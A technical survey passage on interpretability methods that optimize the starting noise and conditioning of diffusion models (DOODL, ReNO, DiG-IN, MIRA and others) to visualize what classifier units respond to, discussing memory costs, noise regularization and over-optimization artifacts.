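Most of this storage is avoidable because the results inside a denoiser pass take far more memory than the images or codes between passes. In one model used in *Trajectory Stitching for Solving Inverse Problems with Flow-Based Models* (Denker, Kereta and colleagues, 2026), the results inside a pass take about 550 MB, compared with about 0.19 MB for the image or code between passes. A Stable Diffusion code has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 values, or 64 kilobytes, so 50 of them fit in about 3 MB. Checkpointing stores only these codes and reruns the denoiser at each step when the backward calculation reaches it. One update then takes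 50 forward passes to sample, 50 more to recompute and 50 backward passes.

D-Flow, DiG-IN and *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) all use checkpointing. In the last of these, 50-step runs of Stable Diffusion fit in 15 GB.

Wallace and colleagues decided against it, because they calculated that at constant memory it would slow each backward pass by a factor equal to the number of steps. That is true only if one doesn't keep even the small codes. They used EDICT instead, a sampler from their own earlier work that can run exactly in reverse. A DDIM step has the form x′ = a x + b ε_θ(x), where a and b depend on the two noise levels, and one can't easily solve it for x because x also appears inside the denoiser. EDICT carries two copies of the code, x and y, and uses each to denoise the other:

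x̃ = a x + b ε_θ(y)

ỹ = a y + b ε_θ(x̃)

x′ = p x̃ + (1 − p) ỹ

y′ = p ỹ + (1 − p) x′

The mixing weight p, set to 0.93, stops the copies from drifting apart. To reverse a step, one solves the last two lines for ỹ and x̃, then computes y = (ỹ − b ε_θ(x̃))/a and x = (x̃ − b ε_θ(y))/a. This rebuilds each earlier code when it is needed to compute the gradient, so memory doesn't grow with the number of steps. But every step takes two denoiser passes, so an update takes 100 passes to sample, 100 to rebuild the codes and 100 backward. EDICT therefore needs twice as many passes as checkpointing and saves only about 3 MB. Its exact reversal is more useful for editing, where one needs the starting noise of an existing photograph.

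Adjoint methods treat the sampler as a differential equation. With σ = √((1 − α)/α) and x̄ = x_t/√α, DDIM follows dx̄/dσ = ε_θ, and the gradient g of the objective with respect to x̄ obeys

dg/dσ = −(∂ε_θ/∂x̄)ᵀ g

The basic version solves both equations backward from the finished image. With only a few steps, the backward run doesn't retrace the forward one, so the gradient is slightly wrong. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Accurate Guided Diffusion Sampling through Symplectic Adjoint Method*, keep the values of x̄ from the forward run and evaluate the derivative there. For DDIM steps, this is the ordinary chain rule with checkpointing. In their measurements, a two-step chain used 28.63 GB of memory with everything stored and 15.66 GB with the symplectic method, whose memory use barely grows for longer chains.

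### Shorter and broken chains

Pan and colleagues' symplectic adjoint guidance changes the intermediate image at each step, as ordinary guidance does, rather than optimizing the starting noise. It replaces the one-step estimate x̂₀ with the result of a short run of n coarse steps from x_t. The classifier then receives a sharper image, and the gradient passes back through n denoiser passes, instead of one as in ordinary guidance or fifty as in optimization through the whole sampler. With n = 1, the method is the same as FreeDoM.

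To choose n, they guided Stable Diffusion toward the style of a reference picture during 40 of 100 sampling steps and made 20 images for each setting. At n = 1, the content was distorted and the style weak. Both improved with larger n, but the style loss fell little beyond about n = 4, so they used 4 or 5 in most experiments. Style is an easy test, however, because it depends mostly on colour and texture. A unit that responds to a particular arrangement of parts may need a longer chain in the early steps, when the layout is not yet fixed.

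Denker and colleagues split the sampling chain into segments by treating the intermediate images as separate variables and penalizing the difference between each one and the image that the sampler would produce from its predecessor. The gradient then passes through only one short segment at a time, so memory use doesn't depend on the number of steps. A variant that needs less computation replaces each segment's derivative with the identity matrix. *P-Flow* (2026) uses a substitute gradient to avoid differentiating through the chain, but each update still requires a full run of the sampler.

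Both methods were designed for image restoration, where a measurement already determines much of the image. *P-Flow* leaves nonlinear objectives, such as a classifier's output, to future work. The shortcuts also drop the covariance from the gradient, which could bring back adversarial speckle when the objective is a classifier's output.

### The DOODL loop

DOODL starts from one random draw of noise for Stable Diffusion and repeats these steps:

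1. Copy the starting noise into the pair x and y, run EDICT for 50 steps and decode both results.
2. Take 16 random square crops of each image, apply the classifier or other scoring network to them, and average the loss.
3. Backpropagate the loss to the starting noise and multiply the gradient by the step size.
4. Clip every value of the result to the range from −10⁻³ to 10⁻³.
5. Add 0.9 times the previous update (momentum).
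6. Subtract the total from the starting noise, and add fresh Gaussian noise with variance 10⁻⁴.
7. Average the two copies of the starting noise, and rescale the average to the norm of the original draw.

The crops serve the same purpose as the random alterations of Shen and colleagues. With clipping and momentum, a value can move by at most 10⁻³/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01 per round, which is also the standard deviation of the added noise. Over 50 rounds, a steady gradient can move a value by almost 0.5, while the random changes largely cancel and contribute about 0.07. The noise therefore perturbs the search slightly but doesn't turn it into sampling. Clipping also changes the direction of the update, because it shrinks large values and leaves small ones unchanged.

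Averaging the two copies is necessary because they receive different gradients and drift apart, which lowers image quality. To match a text, Wallace and colleagues used a step size of 0.1, compared with 30 for one-step guidance. They attribute the difference to momentum and to gradients that grow as they pass repeatedly through the denoiser.

### Keeping the noise typical

The rescaling in step 7 relies on Gaussian noise having a nearly constant norm in high dimensions. For an array of 16,384 values, the norm is close to √16,384 = 128, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so practically every draw lies between 125 and 131. At the highest noise level, the denoiser was trained almost entirely on arrays with norms in this range, and its output is unreliable when the norm is much larger or smaller.

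A penalty can do the same job more gently. The obvious choice, ‖z‖²/2 from the Gaussian density, pulls every value toward zero, far from any ordinary draw. Ben-Hamu and colleagues, Denker and colleagues and Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, all use the density of the norm instead. For an array of d values, they add to the objective a multiple of

K(z) = (d − 1) log ‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2

which is highest when the norm is √(d − 1), again about 128. (The formula printed in *D-Flow* has the opposite sign, so minimizing it as written would push the norm away from this value.)

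In the one-dimensional example, the noise and the data have the same distribution, so an ideal sampler with very many steps leaves z unchanged (G(z) = z). Unpenalized optimization therefore ends at 2, where the unit's response is highest. With d = 1, the logarithm drops out of K, so the penalized search maximizes −5(z − 2)² − z²/2 and ends at the correct peak, 20/11 ≈ 1.82.

Controlling the norm achieves much less when z has thousands of values, because the norm barely depends on any one direction. Moving z by ten standard deviations to create a speckle would almost never happen by chance. Yet if the move is perpendicular to the original noise, the norm rises only from 128 to √(128² + 10²) ≈ 128.4, well within its normal variation. An array of all ones also has a norm of 128, though it looks nothing like noise.

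Tang and colleagues therefore test more than the norm. They divide the noise into short vectors, usually pairs of values. For Gaussian noise, the average of these vectors is close to zero, and the average outer product of each vector with itself is close to the identity matrix. Known inequalities give upper bounds on the probability of a given deviation from these values, and the method adds the logarithms of these bounds to the objective as a penalty.

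Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, match several moments (average powers) of the noise values, and the strengths of the waves that make up the array, to those of Gaussian noise. They show that matching the values alone isn't enough with a test on the prompt "A car", in which noise with the right distribution of values but a visible pattern in their arrangement produced a degraded picture. They average the wave strengths over groups of 16 frequencies before comparing them, because forcing each frequency to its most likely strength would remove the natural variation of noise.

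Both methods compute their penalties on randomly shuffled copies of the noise, so that the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary ordering. But shuffling also destroys the patterns one wants to detect. For example, if one sorts an array of Gaussian noise and then shuffles it, the result is statistically identical to fresh noise. Averaged over many shuffles, the penalties can therefore constrain which values occur, but not how they are arranged. Detecting a pattern would also require testing the array in its original order.

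### Exploding gradients

Eyring et al. and Denker et al. warn that a gradient may explode or vanish over many denoiser passes. This can happen even with a perfect denoiser. Suppose half the data lie around −1 and half around 1, each group with a standard deviation of 0.25. In one dimension, an ideal deterministic sampler preserves order, so it sends negative noise values to the left group and positive ones to the right. Near the middle of a group, the output G(z) changes by about 0.4 per unit of z. At z = 0, where the output switches groups, the rate is about 745.

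Let the unit prefer the left group, with a(x) = −5(x + 1)². At z = 0, the gradient with respect to z is about −7,450. Even with η = 0.01, the next update would send z to about −75, a value that Gaussian noise never takes. Clipping prevents such jumps, and both DOODL and ReNO use it. (ReNO limits the length of the whole gradient, which keeps its direction.)

The example also qualifies Tang and colleagues' proof that each update raises the expected objective if the step size is below 2/L, where L is the maximum rate at which the gradient changes. They consider it reasonable to assume that L is finite, but L can still be too large for any practical step size to meet this condition when a tiny change in the noise turns one kind of picture into another.

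A search that starts from one kind of picture may also never reach a better kind, because the gradient describes only small changes. *CARINOX* (2025), a method for matching images to text, therefore combines gradient steps with exploration of different starting noise. In visualization, using several starting points may also reveal different things the unit responds to.

### Over-optimized images

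Direct noise optimization, the method of Tang and colleagues, goes further than DOODL by using a version of DDIM that adds fresh noise at every step and optimizing all of these noise arrays together with the starting noise. With 50 steps, the search has about 50 times as many values to adjust, and the objective rises faster. The extra freedom may also leave more speckle in the image, because noise added late goes through only a few more denoiser passes that could filter it out.

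Optimizing the starting noise raised aesthetic scores more than generating images at random and keeping the best, and in less time. Ordinary Stable Diffusion images averaged 5.37. Three minutes of optimization reached 7.20, while ten minutes of random generation reached 6.53. Using fewer sampling steps helps when time is limited. With one minute per image, a 20-step sampler reached 6.77 and a 50-step sampler only 5.75.

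Tang and colleagues also show that optimizing the noise too far can produce samples that no longer match the training data or the prompt. They trained a small diffusion model on points in a ring and optimized its noise toward a location outside the ring. After 1,000 updates, every sample had left the ring. A perfect sampler can't produce such points from any noise, so the denoiser must have made errors, which they attribute to atypical noise. In Stable Diffusion, they maximized the average brightness of an image for the prompt "black duck", and after 50 updates the duck was white.

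Their regularizer reduced the problem. Among images of nearly equal brightness for the prompt "black rabbit", those made with the regularizer were more likely to keep the rabbit black, often against a purely bright background. A white rabbit and a black rabbit on a bright background can satisfy the objective about equally well, but a researcher who didn't know that the unit measured brightness might conclude from the first that it detects white fur and from the second that it detects bright backgrounds.

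Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIRA* that no restriction on the noise can be sufficient, because tiny changes to the noise can produce very different images. This reason doesn't fully support their conclusion. In the example with two groups, a tiny change near z = 0 also produces a very different result, but both results are equally realistic.

Their measurements are more convincing. They ran direct noise optimization for 50 updates on 45 simple prompts and compared the images with ordinary Stable Diffusion output using CMMD, a distance between sets of images. The distance was 0.281 for direct noise optimization and 0.063 for MIRA, their own method. When the objective was darkness, direct noise optimization produced almost completely black pictures, and a white cat specified in the prompt disappeared.

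MIRA adds a penalty meant to keep the finished image's distribution close to the one the original noise would give. The exact penalty can't be computed, so the method instead compares the squared lengths of the denoiser's score estimates along the two runs. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images to those of direct noise optimization in 80.3% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In a separate study with the larger SDXL model and a different scoring network as the objective, the figure was only 55.8%.

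Visualization doesn't require staying close to the original image, which comes from a random draw and has no connection with the unit. The search can also succeed while departing from the prompt, for example by replacing a duck with a bicycle when the unit responds to wheels. The useful part of MIRA is its check that the sampler is still behaving normally. Comparing only the lengths of the scores lets the image's content change fairly freely.

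Better control of the noise may not remove every artifact. Wallace and colleagues concede that even though DOODL rescales the noise after every update, it warps or deforms content more often than one-step guidance does. Ben-Hamu and colleagues measured a loss of quality in a test on small molecules. Their flow model produced stable molecules 72.2% of the time without optimization, but only 56% to 61% of the time when they optimized the noise for one of six chemical properties.

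### One-step models

ReNO avoids the long chain by using a distilled generator, a new network trained to reach in a single step what a diffusion model reaches in many. The gradient then passes through only one network and the decoder. An ordinary denoiser's one-step estimate is a blurred average, but a distilled model such as SD-Turbo is trained to produce a sharp image. ReNO updates the noise 50 times, using momentum, clipping and the norm penalty K, and keeps the highest-scoring image from the whole search.

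ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds per image, depending on the model. Eyring and colleagues compared it with DOODL, using CLIP's score for how well the image matches the text as the objective for both. DOODL took about 20 minutes and 40 GB of memory per image, while ReNO took 10 seconds and 10 GB. ReNO raised the CLIP score by 0.12 and DOODL by 0.03, though the two methods used different generators.

A higher score could be adversarial, so results from a separate network are more informative. On prompts that assign colours to objects, SD-Turbo scored 0.55 when evaluated by a question-answering network. Optimizing the CLIP score alone raised this to 0.66, so much of the change was detectable by another network, but a measure of aesthetic quality fell from 5.65 to 5.48. Optimizing the scores of four networks together raised the question-answering score to 0.78 and slightly improved the aesthetic score.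 Eyring and colleagues recommend such combinations because the networks offset one another's weaknesses. This isn't possible when the objective is an internal unit, because the unit has no counterpart in other networks.

In another experiment, closer to activation maximization, they optimized the noise to increase one colour channel of a picture of a car and reduce the other two. The car changed colour first, then the background. Limiting the number of updates and the norm of the noise was enough to keep the picture from collapsing into a uniform colour, which would have scored highest.

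Distilled models have a narrower prior, however. Across 50 random starts per prompt, SD-Turbo's images had an average similarity of 0.77, compared with 0.62 for the many-step model it was distilled from. ReNO lowered the similarity to 0.71. If the distilled model can no longer generate what a unit responds to, a faster search won't find it.

Training a network to predict good noise would remove the need for a search. *Retrieval-Augmented Initialization with Dual-Guided Inversion for Flow-Based Inverse Problem Solvers* (2026) describes two examples, NPNet and HyperNoise, both designed to make images follow their prompts better. For visualization, each new unit would probably require its own training, which would be worthwhile only for someone who wanted many images of the same unit.

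## Optimizing noise and conditioning to show what a unit responds to

In a text-to-image model, the image depends on both the starting noise and the conditioning. The conditioning normally comes from a text prompt, but the denoiser receives it as an array of numbers, so a gradient can adjust it in the same way as the noise. *DiG-IN* (Augustin et al.) adjusts both and applies the method to classifier units more thoroughly than any other work has.

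### What the search adjusts

Stable Diffusion normally evaluates the denoiser twice at every step, once with the encoded prompt c and once with the encoding e of an empty prompt. It then exaggerates the difference, a technique known as classifier-free guidance:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t, e) + w (ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, e))

With w = 3, this equals three times the prediction for c minus twice the prediction for e. The image therefore moves toward what c describes and away from what e describes.

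In ordinary use, c and e stay the same throughout the run. DiG-IN gives each of the T steps its own pair and looks for

max a(G(z, c₁, …, c_T, e₁, …, e_T))

over the starting noise z and all the vectors c_t and e_t. G stands for the whole deterministic sampler followed by the decoder, and each update backpropagates through all of it with checkpointing.

Using a separate vector for each step allows the conditioning to differ between the steps that set the layout and those that fill in texture. The idea came from null-text inversion, a photo-editing technique that adjusts the empty-prompt vector at each step to find inputs that reproduce a photograph, so that it can then be edited. Augustin and colleagues extended this by letting the prompt vector vary between steps too.

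Optimizing the conditioning gives the search a lot of freedom. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an encoded prompt has 77 × 768 = 59,136 values. With two such arrays for each of 25 steps, the search can adjust about three million values, compared with 16,384 for the starting noise. The adjusted arrays also don't have to be the encoding of any actual text.

Adjusting the arrays directly also keeps the gradient's path short. In *DiG-IN*, the gradient for c_t passes only through the steps from t onward. *DEXTER* searches for readable words instead, so its gradient has to pass back through the sampler, a text encoder and a language model that chooses the words. The language model stays fixed, and the search adjusts only extra vectors placed in front of its input. In preliminary tests, the gradient that reached these vectors was so small that the search was slow or didn't converge. *DEXTER* therefore records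 which word has given the best average activation so far, and also adjusts the vectors to make the language model predict that word.

### Why the noise hardly moves

DiG-IN's published settings for finding images on which two classifiers disagree are 25 sampling steps and 15 Adam updates, with a learning rate of 0.025 for the conditioning and 0.00025 for the starting noise. Like DOODL, DiG-IN averages the objective over 16 random crops of the image, but it also adds a little noise to each crop.

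Augustin and colleagues don't explain the hundredfold difference between the learning rates. It can't be meant to compensate for gradients of different sizes, because Adam already divides each value's gradient by its recent size. Each update therefore moves a value by roughly the learning rate, however small its gradient. Over 15 updates, a conditioning value can move by about 0.375 and a noise value by only about 0.004.

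A likely reason for the low rate is that the noise has to follow a known distribution. If all 16,384 values moved by 0.004 in the worst direction, the norm of the array would change from 128 to about 128.5, which is within its normal variation, so the norm needs no further control. The low rate also means that DiG-IN mostly searches over conditioning, although the starting noise is formally one of its variables.

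Typical noise doesn't guarantee a typical image, though. Suppose the sampler in the one-dimensional example returns x = z + c, where c is a conditioning value that shifts the data. The search starts at z = 0.5 and c = 0, and the activation −5(x − 2)² has the same gradient for both inputs. If the learning rate for c is 100 times the rate for z, a long enough search ends at z ≈ 0.515 and c ≈ 1.485. The noise is still typical, but the result is 2, the peak of the activation, instead of the correct 1.82. Changing the conditioning changes the prior, and the objective has no term for how unusual the new conditioning is, so the main restraint is the small number of updates.

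### Pictures on which two classifiers disagree

DiG-IN's disagreement task takes a class y and two classifiers f and g, and maximizes p_f(y|x) − p_g(y|x), starting from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. The task comes with the best check of whether DiG-IN's pictures show something real, although it doesn't visualize a unit.

One experiment compared CLIP, classifying images by their similarity to the class names, with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. The search found waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron", stone bridges it labelled "steel arch bridge", and spoons on wooden tables it labelled "wooden spoon". Augustin and colleagues then searched a large web collection for real photographs of the same things, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. It gave two photographs of waffles a probability of 1.00 for "waffle iron", while the ConvNeXt gave them 0.18 and 0.02.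 CLIP also labelled 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts as steel arch bridges.

Only a description of what the generated pictures visibly showed connected them to these photographs, so an invisible pattern in the pictures couldn't have led to the photographs. The pictures of single units have no comparable check.

### From a list of objects to a picture of a unit

For single units, Augustin and colleagues used an SE-ResNet-D 152, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, and studied the last layer before the class outputs. The search needs a starting prompt, which the method finds automatically:

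1. Find the five training photographs that activate the unit most.
2. Ask CogAgent, a model that answers questions about images, to list the important objects in them.
3. For each object, generate eight pictures with the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by its name.
4. Start the search from the prompt whose pictures have the highest mean activation.

The third step partly resolves the ambiguity of top-scoring photographs. If a unit fires on a bird on a branch, the method generates birds and branches separately and measures which activate the unit more.

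A word is often too coarse, however. For two of the units, the best word was "water", yet pictures of water hardly activated them. This table gives the activations for two pictures of each kind:

| Unit | Best word | Top training photographs | Prompt alone | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 494 | water | 7.95 and 7.24 | 0.02 and 2.12 | 17.61 and 16.42 |
| 798 | water | 5.84 and 5.31 | 0.81 and 0.35 | 10.66 and 12.83 |
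| 90 | hill | 7.57 and 5.89 | 0.23 and 2.51 | 7.90 and 15.13 |

Units 494 and 798 belong to a group of four that all respond to some kind of water. Pictures optimized for these units reached mean activations between 12.66 and 18.21, while no unit's mean activation exceeded 2.67 on pictures made for another unit in the group. Augustin and colleagues conclude that each unit responds to a specific type of water. They found similar groups for leaves and for reddish sand, where one unit responds more to piles and another more to larger chunks.

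The generated pictures produce higher activations than any of the photographs on which the network was trained. In 16 further examples, the mean activation of the generated pictures was always above the training maximum, by 3% in the closest case and by a factor of about two in the largest. Part of the excess probably arises because this network computes each last-layer unit as an average over all positions in the picture, so a picture filled with the right kind of water scores higher than a photograph that also contains a boat and some sky. But an adversarial pattern would also raise the activation and could be specific to one unit, so neither the high values nor the low cross-activations rule out such patterns. The evidence in favor of DiG-IN is that its pictures are easy to interpret and differ in visible ways.

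### Changing a unit in a real photograph

DiG-IN can also start from a photograph and raise or lower a unit's activation while keeping the main object fixed. Augustin and colleagues used this to examine units labeled "core" or "spurious" for a class in Salient ImageNet, an annotated version of ImageNet. A core unit responds to the object itself, and a spurious one to something that often appears with it.

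The method first inverts the photograph x̂ into starting noise and per-step vectors. A segmentation network then provides a mask S that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and the search maximizes

a(x) − 250 ‖S(x − x̂)‖² − 25 ‖S′(u − û)‖²

where u and û are the compressed codes of the new image and the photograph, and S′ is the mask at the size of the code. The penalties hold the object in place and leave the background free. These searches use 20 sampling steps and 20 updates, with rates of 0.01 for the conditioning and 0.001 for the noise. The noise can therefore move about five times as far as in the disagreement task, though still only by about 0.02 per value.

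Unit 870 is supposedly spurious for "fiddler crab". In one photograph, its activation was 2.24 and the classifier's confidence was 0.93. Raising the unit to 5.74 made the background sandier and increased the confidence to 0.99. Lowering it to 0.02 removed the sand and reduced the confidence to 0.04, even though the crab had barely changed. Unit 565 had the same effect for prairie chickens, with dry grass in place of sand. The pixel search used in Salient ImageNet raised unit 870 to 9.76, but the picture showed mostly artificial patterns and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" was 0.00.

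Raising a spurious unit's activation doesn't always increase the classifier's confidence in the associated class. Unit 595 is supposedly spurious for "bee", yet raising its activation lowered the confidence in "bee" in five of the six photographs shown. In one, the activation rose from 4.13 to 14.61 while the confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.65. Other units also respond to the altered background, and their combined effect can outweigh that of the unit being raised.

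To measure where the activation comes from, Augustin and colleagues computed a heatmap of each unit's activation on the altered photographs and added up the share that lay outside the object:

| Class | Unit | Label | Share outside the object | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prairie chicken | 565 | spurious | 0.82 | 6.45 |
| Fiddler crab | 870 | spurious | 0.86 | 3.14 |
| Great white shark | 1697 | spurious | 0.77 | 5.22 |
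| American alligator | 341 | spurious | 0.83 | 5.76 |
| Prairie chicken | 1297 | core | 0.44 | 5.29 |
| Fiddler crab | 952 | core | 0.50 | 7.07 |
| Koala | 1571 | core | 0.33 | 6.73 |
| Leonberg (a dog breed) | 1065 | core | 0.31 | 5.86 |

The two groups' values don't overlap, but Augustin and colleagues caution that the method inflates them. Because the penalties limit changes to the object, the search has to raise the activation by changing the background, even for a core unit. A value of 0.50 doesn't mean that half of unit 952's ordinary response to crabs comes from the beach. The share also depends on how much of the picture the object fills, and a koala may fill more of it than a shark. The fairest comparisons are within a class, which give 0.82 against 0.44 for prairie chickens and 0.86 against 0.50 for fiddler crabs.

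These units are also a relatively easy test because they belong to an adversarially robust ResNet-50, the network that Salient ImageNet annotates (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024, *Diffexplainer*). Robust networks have more meaningful gradients than ordinary ones, so the SE-ResNet pictures are better evidence about ordinary classifiers.

A last experiment tested whether a background feature can trigger a class by itself. It raised a weighted combination of last-layer units, rather than a single unit, that earlier work by the same group had linked to "great white shark". Starting from a photograph of a fireboat, the search changed the surface of the water and drew no part of a shark, yet the classifier's confidence in "great white shark" rose from 0.02 to 0.29. Starting from an alligator, it rose from 0.09 to 0.41. These confidences were low, but with a thousand classes they were enough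 to make the shark the top prediction in both pictures, although the boat and the alligator were still visible. The corresponding feature for "fireboat", a jet of water, had a much larger effect, raising the confidence in that class from 0.00 to 0.97 on a photograph of a grey whale.

### How much the starting prompt decides

DiG-IN makes only 15 or 20 updates from a carefully chosen prompt, so the prompt may determine most of what the final picture shows. It doesn't determine everything, because two searches for the water units started from the same word and ended with pictures that activated different units. But both pictures still showed water. Augustin and colleagues don't report starting from a prompt that names the wrong object, so it's unclear whether the search could have found water by itself.

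Some evidence suggests that such a search can go further. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) looked for images in which a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, reports an object that isn't there. They optimized only the conditioning and used a distilled one-step model to reduce computation. The objective rewarded the answer "Yes" to a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" and penalized any sign of a leopard found by a separate object detector. Each search started from one of 50 prompts written by a language model, and they used the finished picture to retrieve similar real photographs.

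For the model PaliGemma, this led to 3,895 groups of misleading photographs, compared with 1,892 when the prompts themselves were the queries. Some groups were unexpected, such as beads that the model took for a leopard. The photographs found through optimized pictures were also further from the nearest starting prompt, as measured by CLIP. Part of that difference comes from the search method, because a search by text returns photographs that match the text. The larger number of groups is stronger evidence that the optimization found something new. Still, a question about a named object gives the search more information than an unnamed unit does.

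The obvious way to test whether a picture reflects the classifier unit or the prompt would be to repeat the search from several prompts, including an uninformative one such as "a photograph". If the pictures agree, the unit probably determined their content, but if each one only elaborates on its own prompt, the prompt did.

### One picture for each unit

Augustin and colleagues say they aim to show one concept per unit, not a complete list. If a unit responds to both waterfalls and glass, the method would show only the one that gave the search a better starting point. A simple improvement would be to run the search from every object on CogAgent's list instead of only the best one, though each extra search takes as much computation as the first.

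DiffExplainer, the prompt search that Zhou and colleagues used as a baseline, has a different way of producing several pictures. It optimizes part of a prompt, in the simplest case a single artificial word t, to raise the average activation over all starting noise:

max E_z[a(G(z, t))]

In practice, the method draws new noise at every update. Pennisi and colleagues found that with fixed noise, the prompt overfitted and did not work with other noise. With fresh noise, one optimized prompt can generate any number of images, and the features they share are likely to affect the unit's activation.

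The same overfitting probably affects DiG-IN, which tunes about three million values around a single array of noise. That may help it find one image that the unit responds to very strongly, but the optimized conditioning can't serve as a general description of the unit unless it also works with other noise. Testing it on a few new arrays would take one sampler run each, and would show which features of the image come from the conditioning and which come from the original noise.

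Even DiffExplainer's pictures vary only around one prompt, so a unit with two unrelated preferences may still need two searches.

### What the diffusion model gets wrong

DiG-IN's pictures inherit the faults of Stable Diffusion. Unit 73 of the SE-ResNet seems to respond to hands or feet, and its pictures show the malformed hands and feet that Stable Diffusion was known for. These errors are easy to recognize, but similar errors would be harder to spot in a less familiar subject, such as a machine part.

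A concept that the diffusion model can't generate at all would be worse, because the search would return the nearest thing the model can generate, or fail. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but say they didn't encounter it. Their procedure makes it hard to notice, though, because the search always starts from something that Stable Diffusion can generate, and a moderately high activation would look like success. Comparing the result with the top training photographs gives a partial check, since a generated picture whose activation is well below theirs has probably missed something.

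The search can also run out of updates. Augustin and colleagues report that some searches starting from photographs fail to reach their target within 20 updates. In one example, a classifier labelled a photograph "paintbrush" when the official label was "face powder", and the search raised the classifier's confidence in "face powder" only from 0.02 to 0.30. Allowing more updates might help, but it would also let the inputs move further from those used to train the diffusion model.

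The classifier visibly affects the result even when the photograph and the prompt stay the same. Augustin and colleagues turned a photograph of a custard apple into a jackfruit once with each of four classifiers. The picture made with a vision transformer got confidences between 0.72 and 0.99 from all four. The picture made with EVA02 got 0.81 from EVA02 itself but only 0.03, 0.22 and 0.28 from the others. We can't tell from these confidences alone whether EVA02 responds to different features of a jackfruit or the search raised its confidence partly through adversarial detail.

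### Searching the image code directly

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, leave the sampler out of the search altogether. They visualize features inside Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the diffusion model is the network under study rather than an aid for studying another one. The variable is the compressed image code u. Each update usually proceeds as follows:

1. Add the amount of noise that belongs to a chosen noise level.
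2. Run the denoiser as far as the layer of interest and read off the feature.
3. Backpropagate to u and change it with Adam.

The first step is optional because it improved some pictures and made others worse. A feature is either a single channel of the layer or an output of a sparse autoencoder, an added network trained to separate the layer's activity into simpler components. One search uses 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.05. It takes about a minute on a data-centre graphics card because no update has to run the whole sampler.

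This search is faster because it skips the chain of denoising steps, but that also means no such chain filters the gradient. At 0.05 per update, a value of the code could move by about 5 over the search, while ordinary values mostly lie between −3 and 3. The search can therefore leave the range that the decoder handles well. Szokalski and Modrzejewski penalize values outside this range and, for sparse-autoencoder features, also keep the mean and standard deviation of the code near 0 and 1. They also dampen high frequencies in the gradient and randomly shift, rotate and resize the code.

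Even with these measures, the search collapsed into high-frequency noise for every feature they tested when it started from random noise. They therefore generate the first image by running Stable Diffusion while artificially strengthening the chosen feature, and start the search from that image's code. This first image is often uninformative by itself. For one feature, it showed only grey-beige strokes, which the search turned into strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The training images that activated the feature had little in common except this diagonal composition, so it would have been hard to spot by browsing them.

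The single channels gave much less readable pictures. One picture drove its channel to an activation of 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal operation, and showed a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Sparse-autoencoder features often gave clear images, such as roses or human figures. The evidence is qualitative and covers one layer, with tuning on the first 30 channels and the first 30 autoencoder features. Still, it suggests that a picture is sometimes unreadable because the unit responds to several different things, not because the search failed. The same could be true of units in a classifier.

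This way of generating the first image is harder to apply to classifiers. A classifier's unit is not part of the diffusion model, so one can't strengthen it while the image is being generated. The first image would have to come from another source, such as DiG-IN's list of objects, and the search would then depend on that choice too.

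## The denoising loss as a penalty on the pixels

In a pixel search, the denoiser replaces the handmade penalty R(x) of ordinary activation maximization. *Diffusion models as plug-and-play priors* (Graikos, Jojic and colleagues, 2022) showed that the denoiser's training loss can serve as the new penalty.

### From a bound to a penalty

The natural penalty would be −log p(x), but a diffusion model doesn't provide p(x) directly. Many sequences of noisy images could end in x, and p(x) adds up the model's probability for all of them. Write h for such a sequence. A standard inequality gives a lower bound:

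log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x, h) − log r(h|x)]

Here the average runs over the sequences that arise from adding noise to x, and r(h|x) is their known density.

The right-hand side splits into one term for each noise level. Each term compares two Gaussian distributions for the next, less noisy image: the correct one, which depends on x, and the model's, which depends on the denoiser's prediction. Both have the same variance, so only the distance between their means matters, and this distance is proportional to the denoiser's error. Up to a constant,

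−log p(x) ≤ Σ w_t E‖ε − ε_θ(√α x + √(1 − α) ε, t)‖²

where w_t is a weight for each noise level. This is the training loss for a single image, except that the network now stays fixed and the image changes. Training usually sets every weight to 1, and Graikos and colleagues do the same.

To bring in the classifier, they look for a simple distribution as close as possible to the target q(x) = p(x) exp(λ a(x)) / Z. The simplest choice puts all its probability on one image, and finding the best such image means minimizing

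F(x) = Σ E‖ε − ε_θ(√α x + √(1 − α) ε, t)‖² − λ a(x)

The resulting image approximates a peak of the target distribution rather than a sample from it, because a single point can't represent spread and fits best where the density is highest. Different runs may find different peaks, but the results aren't distributed according to the target. Graikos and colleagues also derive a version with a small Gaussian around the image, which describes only the neighbourhood of one peak.

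### The search loop

The search starts from random pixels x and a list of noise levels, ordered from high to low. At each level it does the following:

1. Draw fresh noise ε and compute x_t = √α x + √(1 − α) ε.
2. Run the denoiser on x_t and compute its squared error, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖².
3. Run the classifier on x, without the added noise, and subtract λ a(x) from the error.
4. Take a gradient step on x that lowers the result.

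Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the denoiser. The classifier receives x without the added noise, but x itself starts as noise, so the early classifier gradients come from an image unlike any photograph.

The classifier's gradient also reaches the pixels without the covariance filtering that a guided step applies, so it adds speckle that the penalty must then remove.

### Why the noise level falls

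Graikos and colleagues found it hard to steer an image toward a peak when they used all noise levels at once. They therefore lower the noise gradually, so that the early steps explore coarsely and the later ones settle on a nearby peak.

A calculation for Gaussian data shows what each noise level contributes. Suppose the data have standard deviation s in some direction, and the current image lies at x in that direction. With a perfect denoiser, the part of the expected error that depends on x is

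α(1 − α) x² / (αs² + 1 − α)²

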